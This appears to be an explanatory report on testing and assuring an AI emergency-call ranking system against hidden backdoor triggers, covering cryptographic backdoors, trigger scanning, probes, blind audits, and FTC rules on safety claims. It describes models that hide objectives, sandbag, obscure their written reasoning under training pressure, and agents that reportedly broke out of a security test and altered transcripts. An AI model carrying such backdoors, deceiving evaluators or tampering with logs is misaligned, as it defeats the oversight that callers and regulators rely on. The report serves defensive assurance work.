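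A tester who thinks of snow can test in it, so Srivastava also considers an adaptive tester, who chooses each input based on the earlier answers. For this case, the proof assumes that a random-looking rule scatters the trigger over the possible inputs, so no guess is better than any other. The chance of hitting the trigger in m tries is at most mε, or 10% with the same figures. The error is at least (εL/4) × (1 − mε), or about two wrong rankings in a million calls.

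Two in a million is not alarming because, as the paper states, real calls hit an evenly scattered trigger no more often on average than test calls do. The real rate can be far above the test rate only if someone on the deployment side has privileged information about which inputs are triggers. The adaptive result alone therefore doesn't show that a skilled tester would miss a large risk.

The third result supplies the privileged information through a cryptographic trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when the function maps the second part to the first. In the call software, the parts could be two long identification codes attached to the call record. Someone with the key can make every real input a trigger. If each part is 128 bits long, a tester who tries a billion random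 pairs has less than one chance in 10^29 of finding a trigger.

This works only if the tester cannot compute the function. Otherwise, the tester could pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and set off the trigger at once. The proof also relies on the standard but unproven assumption that such functions exist. Srivastava states that the bounds concern worst-case models built for the purpose and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave like this. The bounds rule out a guarantee, based on outputs alone, that covers every possible model.

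### Backdoors built to defeat the search

Researchers have designed models with locks of this kind. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loans. The firm delivers an accurate classifier, then sells customers a service that changes the last few digits of the amount they request so that the classifier always approves the loan.

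Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid signature and, if so, gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester without the key who sees only outputs cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Even a tester who has captured some triggered inputs cannot make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this type of backdoor can survive further training.

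That guarantee does not cover an inspector with white-box access, who can read the weights and might notice the signature check. The second construction covers such an inspector but works for far fewer models. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data.

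Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a method called random Fourier features and for simple networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof does not carry over to a pre-trained model because the proof needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later researchers extended the idea to language models, using a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. The original version is not hard to build. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, and their statistical tests found no detectable difference between the backdoored and clean models. They did not try to reproduce the proof of hardness.

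The result closest to the call software concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built a cryptographic check into a transformer's weights. They call the backdoor unelicitable because a defender cannot trigger it, even with the weights and automated search tools. Red-teaming such a model will therefore not reveal the backdoor, however long it lasts. But the backdoor is not fully undetectable, because an assessor who inspects the weights may still see that something is there.

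Goldwasser and colleagues also offer a partial defence that adds random noise to each input and averages the model's answers. The noise can spoil the small change that carries the signature. But the defender has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design around it.

In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, draws on this defence to distinguish checking a model in advance from checking each input as it arrives. A backdoor that nobody could find before launch may still be detectable when someone uses it. ARC proved this is possible in a simplified game where chance picks the trigger and the defender has unlimited computing power. With realistic computing power, an attacker can defeat the check in the worst case, though ARC thinks information about how the model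 was trained could restore the defender's advantage.

### How far targeted testing helps

These proofs all concern triggers that are as hard to find as possible. Triggers that researchers have produced by ordinary training are often imprecise, as Hu and colleagues found with file paths and Dubiński and colleagues found with fish recipes. A tester who tries an input similar to such a trigger may set it off.

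Testers can also choose which inputs to test instead of sampling at random. Suppose the company serves 500 districts and suspects that a district name could be a trigger. It can write twenty calls naming each district, for the same total of 10,000. If one of those names is the trigger, it will appear twenty times, whereas random sampling had a 9.5% chance of including it at all. Even if the trigger works only 7% of the time, the company has about a 77% chance of seeing a failure.

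Kaur gives a way to measure how much evidence this sort of search provides. Suppose a red-teaming campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. To match that with random prompts, at a harm rate of one in 1,000, a tester would need about 4,400 clean results. The percentages are illustrative, but the calculation needs both. If the campaign also found harm in 85% of safe models, finding nothing would be much weaker evidence. An assessor cannot calculate the strength of the evidence if a company reports how many attacks it tried but not how often the same attacks succeed against models known to contain triggers.

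That success rate is hard to obtain for hidden triggers. The company can plant district-name triggers in practice models and count how many its testers find, but this count is little guide to how often they would find a trigger based on a date, or on two codes in the call record.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also offers a theoretical reply to the cryptographic results. It considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels in poisoned data, by choosing which training examples carry the bad response. Training on those examples is a way of learning the trigger rule, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too.

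Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the secret was designed to be computationally hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This is good news about poisoned web text and fine-tuning data, but of limited use before launch because the defender needs inputs already known to be triggers. The call company has none until its testers find some or something goes wrong. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, tamper with the randomness of training, or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key. The original developer could do any of these, and anyone who redistributes the file could edit its weights.

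Targeted testing can also make a model's behaviour less representative. Twenty calls for each of 500 districts do not look like a night's traffic, and a model that can detect tests may behave differently as a result. If the developer has used adversarial training, there may be no near misses left to find, as in *Sleeper Agents*.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves more generally that a model that can tell apart everything its evaluator can, and more, can answer as if it could not. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model draws some distinction, such as between a test and a real call, but without the model's cooperation they can't show that it doesn't. The theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular model hides a distinction it can draw.

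How much weight an assessor should give a targeted search depends on how a trigger might have entered the model. The search is worth requiring for training accidents and crude poisoning, because related inputs often set off the same behaviour, which gives a good search a real chance of finding it. But someone who controlled the file of downloaded weights could have built in a trigger that no practical search would find, and even three million clean calls by the company would be no evidence against that.

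## Evidence from inside the model and from its training records

Behavioural tests can miss a trigger that no tester would think to try. An assessor may therefore want to examine the activity inside the model, the reasoning it writes out, or the records its developer kept during training. Which of these the assessor can examine depends on their access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access to a model. Seth and Sankarapu use a similar scale that also includes documentation.

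| Access | What the assessor gets | What it allows | Available for the call software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Behavioural tests, and reading any written reasoning the model shows | Yes |
| Grey-box | Some internal activity or output probabilities | Probes and some searches for triggers | Yes |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis, without copying the weights | Nearly everything below | Not needed |
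| White-box | The weights themselves | Every method of internal inspection | Yes, because the base model is open-weight |
| Documentation | Records of data, training and decisions | Tracing where the model and its data came from | Only for the company's own fine-tuning, unless the original developer helps |

Anyone can inspect the weights of the model that the call software runs on, but perhaps nobody outside the original developer can see how those weights were produced. With a closed commercial model, the developer holds both the weights and the training records and decides what outsiders may see, unless the law requires otherwise. Seth and Sankarapu found that the access developers grant voluntarily is overwhelmingly behavioural.

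### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to predict one property of the model's behaviour, such as whether an answer is deceptive. To build one, a researcher records the activations for examples with and without the property, then finds the direction in which the two groups differ. The probe scores a new input by how far its activations lie in that direction.

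In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a probe for the models from *Sleeper Agents* without using any triggers. They paired questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answers "yes" and "no", and built the probe from the difference in activations between the two. According to Matsuoka, probes on these models scored above 0.99, close to perfect separation. Seth and Sankarapu cite later work in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

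These results don't show that a probe can rule out a backdoor before launch. A probe reads the activations for one input at a time, and a backdoored model may process a call without the trigger just as a model with no backdoor would. If none of the 10,000 test calls contains the trigger, running a probe on them adds little evidence.

Probes are more useful while the software is in service, when triggered calls may arrive. Suppose a probe caught 95% of triggered failures and raised false alarms on 1% of other calls. A million calls a year would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If the trigger occurred naturally ten times in that year, about one alarm in a thousand would be real, and dispatchers would soon ignore the alarms. But if an attacker made fifty triggered calls in one day, that day's alarms would rise from about 27 to about 75, which a supervisor could notice.

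A probe that detects a trigger can also miss what controls the resulting behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. A company that suppresses the features that detect a trigger may therefore leave the harmful behaviour in place.

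A probe can also miss a trigger because it detects the wrong property. A deception probe may not respond to a model that has learned to rank calls badly whenever a transcript has a certain layout, because the model isn't hiding anything.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Other methods try to recover the trigger itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to develop such methods. Its organisers built large sets of models, some clean and some with planted triggers, and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports the results.

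*Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) reports that the teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fairly quick because it doesn't need to run many inputs through the model, but it became less effective as models grew larger and more complex. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that activates hidden behaviour. It did better in the later rounds, on larger models, but needed much more computing power.

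Methods developed for image models often worked poorly on language models, which accept far more possible inputs. The final report warns that triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". It also identifies "natural Trojans", which are shortcuts, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, that a model learns by accident and that someone could later exploit.

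Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner for language models in 2026 that does not require knowing the trigger. It relies on backdoored models memorising some of their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model an almost empty prompt, collects the text it produces and looks for fragments that might be triggers. It then inserts each fragment into ordinary prompts and checks for internal patterns and unusually predictable outputs that the researchers had found to be typical of backdoored models. The scanner needs the weights but only has to run the model, which takes much less computation than training it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, which is not the case for a backdoor that ranks certain callers slightly too low.

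*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by a theme, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The paper's alternative method, which compares the suspect model with a fine-tuned one, ranked that text second out of 512, between a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic. An investigator who did not already know the trigger would have had little reason to pick it out.

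A working trigger found by a search is about the best evidence available, because anyone can enter it and watch the model fail. When a scan or a red-teaming campaign finds nothing, the company should report how often the same method finds triggers in models known to contain them, with separate rates for fixed phrases, themes and dates. The rate would be close to zero for a backdoor with a cryptographic lock.

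### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known example in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the automated graders used in training, and to avoid revealing this. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

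Seth and Sankarapu cite the exercise as a success for internal inspection. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success does not show how much the internal tools contributed. The exercise also couldn't show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model without one, because the only model tested had one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an exercise in detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions and the rest not at all. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models using outputs, internal activity and further training, but could not reliably distinguish them from the others. The output-based methods failed because the first team had made its models imitate weaker ones convincingly.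 Probes of internal activity were more promising, but behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could make their results misleading.

Further training worked best at drawing out hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the underperforming models' full performance. However, it sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming on purpose, so an improvement did not prove deliberate underperformance. The method also requires a correct example of the task, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger does not have.

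A later exercise, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in January 2026 as "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", involved models that sabotaged openly. Catching such models is worthwhile, but it is easier than finding one that misranks calls only on a certain date.

An assessor could run a small exercise of this kind on the call software, since the base model's weights are public. The company would make ten copies, plant triggers in five of them and give all ten to auditors. If the auditors flagged four of the five altered copies and one of the five clean ones, they would have cleared 20% of the altered copies and 80% of the clean ones. Clearing the real model would then cut the odds that it has such a trigger by a factor of four. That factor would be rough with so few copies, and it would apply only to triggers like those the company had planted. The main expense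 would be the auditors' time.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. In the call software, this reasoning might mention chest pain and then recommend a high rank. If the developer displays the reasoning, reading it takes little effort and requires no access to the weights. If it includes the caller's district as a reason for a low rank, that is strong evidence of a fault. Ordinary-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that there is no fault, because training can remove the telltale parts and leave the behaviour.

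Google described a case of this in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During a training run, developers penalised the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

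Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout.

A model's reasoning may become less revealing even if the developer penalises only its final output. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for using the words "ground truth" in its final output. The words almost disappeared from its reasoning too, but the model still solved the problem by reading the answer from a variable with that name. An assessor should therefore ask both whether the developer trained on the reasoning and what it rewarded or penalised in the model's answers.

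Developers don't always know at the time whether they are training on a model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally did so in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least its second such incident. A developer's statement that it never trains on reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence than training logs that show which parts of each output the scoring system could see.

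Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

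The stored text may be unreliable. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI security test and into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the evaluation organisation METR assessed. The alterations were small, but METR could not rule out better ones that it had missed. METR also could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. This suggests two inexpensive requirements for the call software: logs that the model cannot edit, and a stored, working copy of every version the company has deployed.

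### Training records

Training records show where a model came from, which an inspector can't learn from the weights. Data provenance covers the source of each text, who supplied or labelled it, which filters the developer applied and which training run used it. A change log lists the runs in order, with the settings and data used for each run and the person who approved it.

Signed checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, connect these records to the actual model. The developer runs the checkpoint file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. If the log gives the fingerprint at the start and end of every run, each run's starting fingerprint should match the previous run's final one. A mismatch reveals an unrecorded step.

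The call company can use a signed fingerprint to check in minutes that it has the file the developer released. This protects against tampering between release and download, but not against anything the developer put into the file.

Insider controls make it harder for one employee to tamper with the model or the log. A developer can require two people to approve each change to the data or code, and store access records where the training staff cannot edit them. The log should also record how the developer generated the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction would not show up in a record of data and code alone. These controls assume that the organisation itself is honest, because a developer that wants to plant a backdoor could also falsify the log it keeps.

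Tlaie and Farrell recommend measuring a model's safety before and after fine-tuning to see whether the adaptation made it worse. The company can make such a comparison itself by running the same calls through the downloaded model and its own version to see where the rankings differ, for instance on transcripts from one centre. The comparison can reveal something that fine-tuning added, but a backdoor already in the downloaded model would be present in both versions.

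### Planted triggers leave better records

To plant a trigger, somebody has to insert documents, change labels, edit a file or start an extra training run. Good records show when each of these was done and often who did it, and an auditor can look for entries that should not be there.

A trigger can arise by accident, without anyone acting improperly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training records describe how a model learned. Each of the separate batches that Murray and colleagues studied had a sensible purpose, and accurate records would have shown that. If CrowdStrike's analysts are right about DeepSeek-R1, complete records would show training on Chinese political rules but would not connect those rules to insecure code for a customer in Tibet.

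The distinction is less sharp for poisoned web text. The developer's archive would contain all 250 of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, among 260 billion tokens. An auditor would have the evidence but would not know what to search for.

Training records become much more useful after somebody finds a failure. Barez and colleagues survey methods that trace a model's output back to training data by matching exact phrases or by estimating how much each example influenced the result. If the call software misranks callers from one district, an investigator could use such a method to find suspicious examples, then train a copy of the model without them and see whether the fault disappears. This can work for accidents as well as attacks, but only if the developer kept the data.

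### How far to trust internal evidence

Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, has recently become less ambitious. Lindsey (3 December 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely to safety work that should produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic now has monitors in its live systems based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

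Even a company that makes these tools, and has every incentive to believe in them, has declined to rely on them alone, so a regulator should not let a company with less expertise do so. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Evidence of a hidden trigger found inside a model can therefore justify withholding approval, but a clean inspection cannot by itself justify granting it.

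Seth and Sankarapu propose a six-part pilot to test how much internal evidence can prove when someone outside the developer has to reproduce it. The developer first claims that the model reliably behaves a certain way in a certain context, such as refusing when asked for detailed help with biological weapons. The verifier must be able to check this claim on examples the developer hasn't seen.

The developer must then supply three kinds of evidence in addition to ordinary test results. The first is a probe that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a prompt calls for the behaviour. The second is an experiment that switches off components and measures the effect, to identify those the behaviour depends on. The third is a comparison showing that the relevant internal pattern was absent before safety training and appeared during it.

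An independent body sets minimum thresholds before the evaluation starts. The probe must score at least 0.95, switching off the components must lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be greater than zero. The verifier reruns the developer's published code in a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret. The rerun is limited to a fixed amount of computing, such as one day on an H100 data-centre chip. The verifier publishes the result even if it cannot reproduce the evidence.

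Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller component experiments are already feasible in sealed environments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full component experiments on models with 405 billion or more weights are not yet feasible in those environments. Neither are comparisons that require the model from before safety training, partly because developers are reluctant to share it.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could be as fragile as test results while looking more scientific. A probe can give the same score every time without measuring what matters for safety, and switching off a component can have a predictable effect even if the dangerous behaviour depends on something else. A developer could also train a model to produce the internal patterns that verifiers look for. They reply that no single method is decisive, but that agreement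 among three different methods is more convincing than any one alone. If the pilot fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

That reply works well against errors specific to one method but poorly against hidden triggers, because the probe, the component experiment and the comparison can all give good results on a backdoored model if the verifier's examples don't contain the trigger. The pilot's rules partly reflect this limit, since they exclude claims that nobody can check on a set of examples. The call company could enter the claim that its software ranks cardiac arrests above sprained ankles in transcripts from the centres it serves, but not the claim that the software has no hidden trigger.

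### Requests for the emergency-call software

The assessor can ask the call company for everything it controls, starting with proof that the downloaded files, including any adapters and templates, match the original release. The assessor can also ask for the complete fine-tuning set, as the company combined it, with a record of who could add, edit or label calls. Checking each batch separately could miss a backdoor that appears only once the batches are combined, like the one in *Homeopathic Learning* by Clarke and colleagues.

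The company should also compare its version with the downloaded model on the same calls and break down the results by centre, language and transcript format. This is its best chance of catching an accident in its own fine-tuning. It should run a trigger scanner on both the original download and the finished software, because clean fine-tuning can make a backdoor work less often without removing it. Each clean result should come with the method's success rate on practice copies containing planted triggers. For live use, the company should keep tamper-resistant logs and working copies of all deployed versions, and could test a probe as an extra alarm.

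Records from the original developer are harder to get. The call company should ask the developer for its data sources, change log, signed checkpoints and insider controls, and for an account of anything in training that could have affected the written reasoning. But the developer published its weights for anyone to use and may have no obligation to this customer. It may refuse, or may not have kept the records. Sawers quotes the TrojAI report's warning that companies building on open-weight models have "little to no control over the training pipelines".

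Inspecting the model's weights cannot recreate those training records, so the assessor should list them as missing and not accept a scan or a probe as a substitute. The company can limit its claim to what its own evidence supports, or rebuild the software on a model whose developer publishes its training data, such as OLMo-3. Rebuilding would require another round of fine-tuning and testing, and someone would still have to search the data.

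## Safety claims that can be defended, and what must be disclosed with them

The call company cannot show that its software is free of hidden triggers, but it can still make true, useful safety claims. The table lists six kinds of claim, starting with those that evidence can support best. The sentences and figures in the table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence needed | A sentence the company could defend | A sentence it could not defend |
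|---|---|---|---|
| A capability is present | A demonstration that others can repeat on the same version | "The software can recognise a cardiac arrest described in Spanish." | "The software recognises every cardiac arrest." |
| A failure rate stays below a stated figure on stated inputs | A random sample of those inputs, reliable grading and a confidence level | "On calls like the 10,000 we drew at random from last year's traffic, the rate of dangerous errors is below 0.03%, at 95% confidence." | "The software is 99.97% safe." |
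| Stated searches found nothing | The search method and its success rate on models with planted triggers | "We tried 500 district names and found no trigger. The same search found seven of the ten triggers we planted in practice copies." | "Red-teaming showed that no place name affects the ranking." |
| The company followed a process | Records made at the time, which an outsider can check | "Two people approved every change to our fine-tuning data, and the assessor has the log." | "Nobody could have tampered with the model." |
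| Harm stays limited even if the model misbehaves | Tests of the safeguard with a model that fails on purpose | "A separate rule sends any call containing 'not breathing' straight to a dispatcher, whatever rank the model gives it." | "Human oversight makes wrong rankings harmless." |
| No hidden trigger exists | Nothing now available is enough | "We cannot rule out a hidden trigger." | "The software contains no backdoor." |

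Tests can prove that a capability is present with one repeatable demonstration, but they cannot prove that it is absent, however many come back clean. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) as saying that it will not designate any system "safe".

The second claim rests on the 3/m bound, which covers only calls like those in the sample. The bound also applies to only one version of the software, so the company needs a fresh sample after each round of fine-tuning before it can repeat the claim.

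A search claim depends on assumptions that testers often leave unstated. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three for tests of dangerous capabilities in existing models: the testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails a test task also cannot do the dangerous task that the test represents, and the testers have elicited everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the concern is people misusing a model, but they don't see how to justify the third when the concern is a model acting on its own.

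One proposal is for regulation to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims, with outside experts reviewing them. If a developer can't justify its assumptions, regulators could halt development. For the call software, a proportionate response would be to refuse the safety claim. The company should disclose that its search of district names assumes a trigger is a single name rather than a name combined with a date.

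A process claim can be true of a model that has a trigger, but it still gives investigators somewhere to start.

The claim that harm stays limited is the most valuable to a regulator, because it can hold even if the model has a trigger. The company can also test it directly by replacing the model with a program that ranks the least urgent calls first, then counting how many life-threatening calls still reach a dispatcher in time. Suppose a date trigger ruins the rankings for a whole day of about 2,700 calls, 100 of them life-threatening. If the separate rule catches 95 of those 100, five patients are in danger instead of 100.

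The rule must not depend on the model it guards against. If the company implements the rule with another copy of the same downloaded model, one trigger could compromise both. Dispatchers are also a weaker safeguard than they seem if they have learned to trust the rankings.

### Fragile assurance and the audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from what the developer observed to what it asserts. A fragile claim may still be true, but they object that people treat it as better supported than it is.

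The company's bounded claim is not fragile if an assessor can rerun the 10,000 calls and get the same result. The claim that the software contains no backdoor is fragile because a backdoored model could produce the same clean record. A statement that the original developer controlled its training data well is also fragile, because nobody outside the developer can check it.

The audit gap is the difference between the access needed for the evidence a law accepts and the access independent verifiers can get. Seth and Sankarapu measure it on their five-level scale of access, from outputs only to inspection by a state with legal powers. They base the verifiers' level on the access that bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

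The scale was applied to 21 instruments, including binding laws, voluntary codes, a vetoed bill and companies' own safety frameworks. Green meant verifiers could already do the checking, amber meant they could do it with special access arrangements, and red meant the necessary access was not in use at scale. Sixteen instruments were rated amber and three red. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution received no colour. AI Verify did best because its claims are mostly limited to those that tests can support, such as robustness to specified inputs.

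The colour coding is less reliable than it looks. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that the colours partly reflect their own judgement of what verifiers ought to be able to obtain. When they recoded the five most debatable amber cases, at least 17 instruments still had a gap for at least one kind of claim.

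One of the four instruments they did check was California's SB 53, which they wrongly describe as having no civil penalties. The text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Their account of independent audits is better supported, since a California Legislature bill analysis records that amendments removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030.

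The colours also don't follow strictly from the stated scale. SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act have the same access code, outputs plus documents, but SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. For SB 53, Seth and Sankarapu reason that the law implicitly requires developers to establish that a model has no hidden objectives. The statute requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to summarise the results, but it doesn't mention hidden objectives. A developer can meet these requirements while admitting that it can't rule out hidden objectives. Recoding the debatable cases changes the colours but not the claims inferred from the laws, so it doesn't test those inferences.

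The 21-instrument count is therefore best read as an informed survey. The definition of fragile assurance doesn't depend on that count and is more useful for the call software. Seth and Sankarapu note that their access scale doesn't work for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can have. The assessor of the call software has the weights and still can't verify that there is no backdoor.

### Safety cases and the comparison with aviation

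Some researchers think good behavioural tests are enough when they form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices act on probabilities without waiting for certainty, and on this view an AI regulator can do the same with a well-tested model.

Seth and Sankarapu accept this for measurable claims but not for claims that something is absent. They argue that failures in aviation and medicine are better understood, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which their products operate, whereas frontier AI has no comparable limits.

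This reply works for a wing but less well for cockpit software, because testing alone can't demonstrate the reliability that software needs, as Butler and Finelli found. Aircraft carry the software anyway, and their regulators rely heavily on how engineers developed it and on backup systems that limit the effects of a single fault.

That precedent supports safety cases, but not ones built mainly on tests. A case for the call software could combine the bounded failure rate, the development records and the separate rule for patients who aren't breathing. It would not have to claim that the model is free of triggers. If any step in the argument does depend on that claim, better testing won't make that step sound.

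Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case of this kind in 2025, in which safeguards limit the harm whether or not the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu answer that such a case holds only while the safeguards work, and that laws often concern the model itself. The first point is a reason to keep testing the call software's safeguard after launch, and the second is a reason to write better laws, since callers' protection depends on the whole system.

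Seth and Sankarapu also concede that the audit gap may be partly deliberate. Regulators in other fields often require documented risk management and incident reporting because they know that complete verification is impossible. Such a rule is reasonable as long as nobody presents compliance as proof that the product has no hidden fault. Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to separate claims of compliance from claims that no hidden fault exists, and to state what tests and documents can establish.

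### The law on misleading safety claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement that a company needs a reasonable basis for any objective claim, express or implied, before publishing it. If an advertisement contains the words "tests prove", the company must have at least the level of proof it advertises.

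When an advertisement doesn't state a level of proof, the FTC weighs the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and the amount of evidence experts consider reasonable. According to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, safety claims usually need "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

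A company needs a reasonable basis for a claim before it makes it, even if it will keep testing the software after launch. In guidance on facial recognition, the FTC (2024) warned sellers that "testing after the fact isn't enough". The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was adequate or how broad an order should be. But a company that had no reasonable basis when it made the claim has broken the law, even if the claim turns out to be true. The call company could not publish "proven safe in rare emergencies" in January and run the supporting tests in June.

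The FTC has already applied this doctrine to claims that an AI system lacked a flaw. IntelliVision Technologies advertised its facial recognition software as having zero gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this, and that it also lacked adequate support for its claim that a photo or video could not fool its anti-spoofing technology. The second claim is close to a claim that no trigger exists, because it is true only if no photo or video can make the system fail.

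IntelliVision had also advertised training on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. The call company could make the same mistake by rewording 500 scripts and advertising 10,000 tests. IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's final order prohibits claims about the software's accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias unless the company has competent and reliable testing to support them.

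A case against Evolv Technology shows how selective reporting can mislead. Evolv sells AI weapon scanners to schools and stadiums. According to the BBC, the FTC alleged that Evolv deceptively advertised them as detecting "all weapons". NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page account of a field test in which the scanner performed relatively well, but withheld a 52-page report on the test. The longer report showed that the scanner had detected only 58% of knives. Someone released the longer report by mistake in response to a records request.

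A statement by Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, describes a second count about Evolv's advertising, which called the testing validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". Ferguson also recounts the allegation that more sensitive settings, which could detect weapons more reliably, raised the false-alarm rate to as much as 50%. A detection rate means little to a buyer who doesn't know which setting produced it or how many false alarms came with it. According to the FTC, the settlement lets certain school customers cancel their contracts and forbids further misrepresentations about what the scanners can detect.

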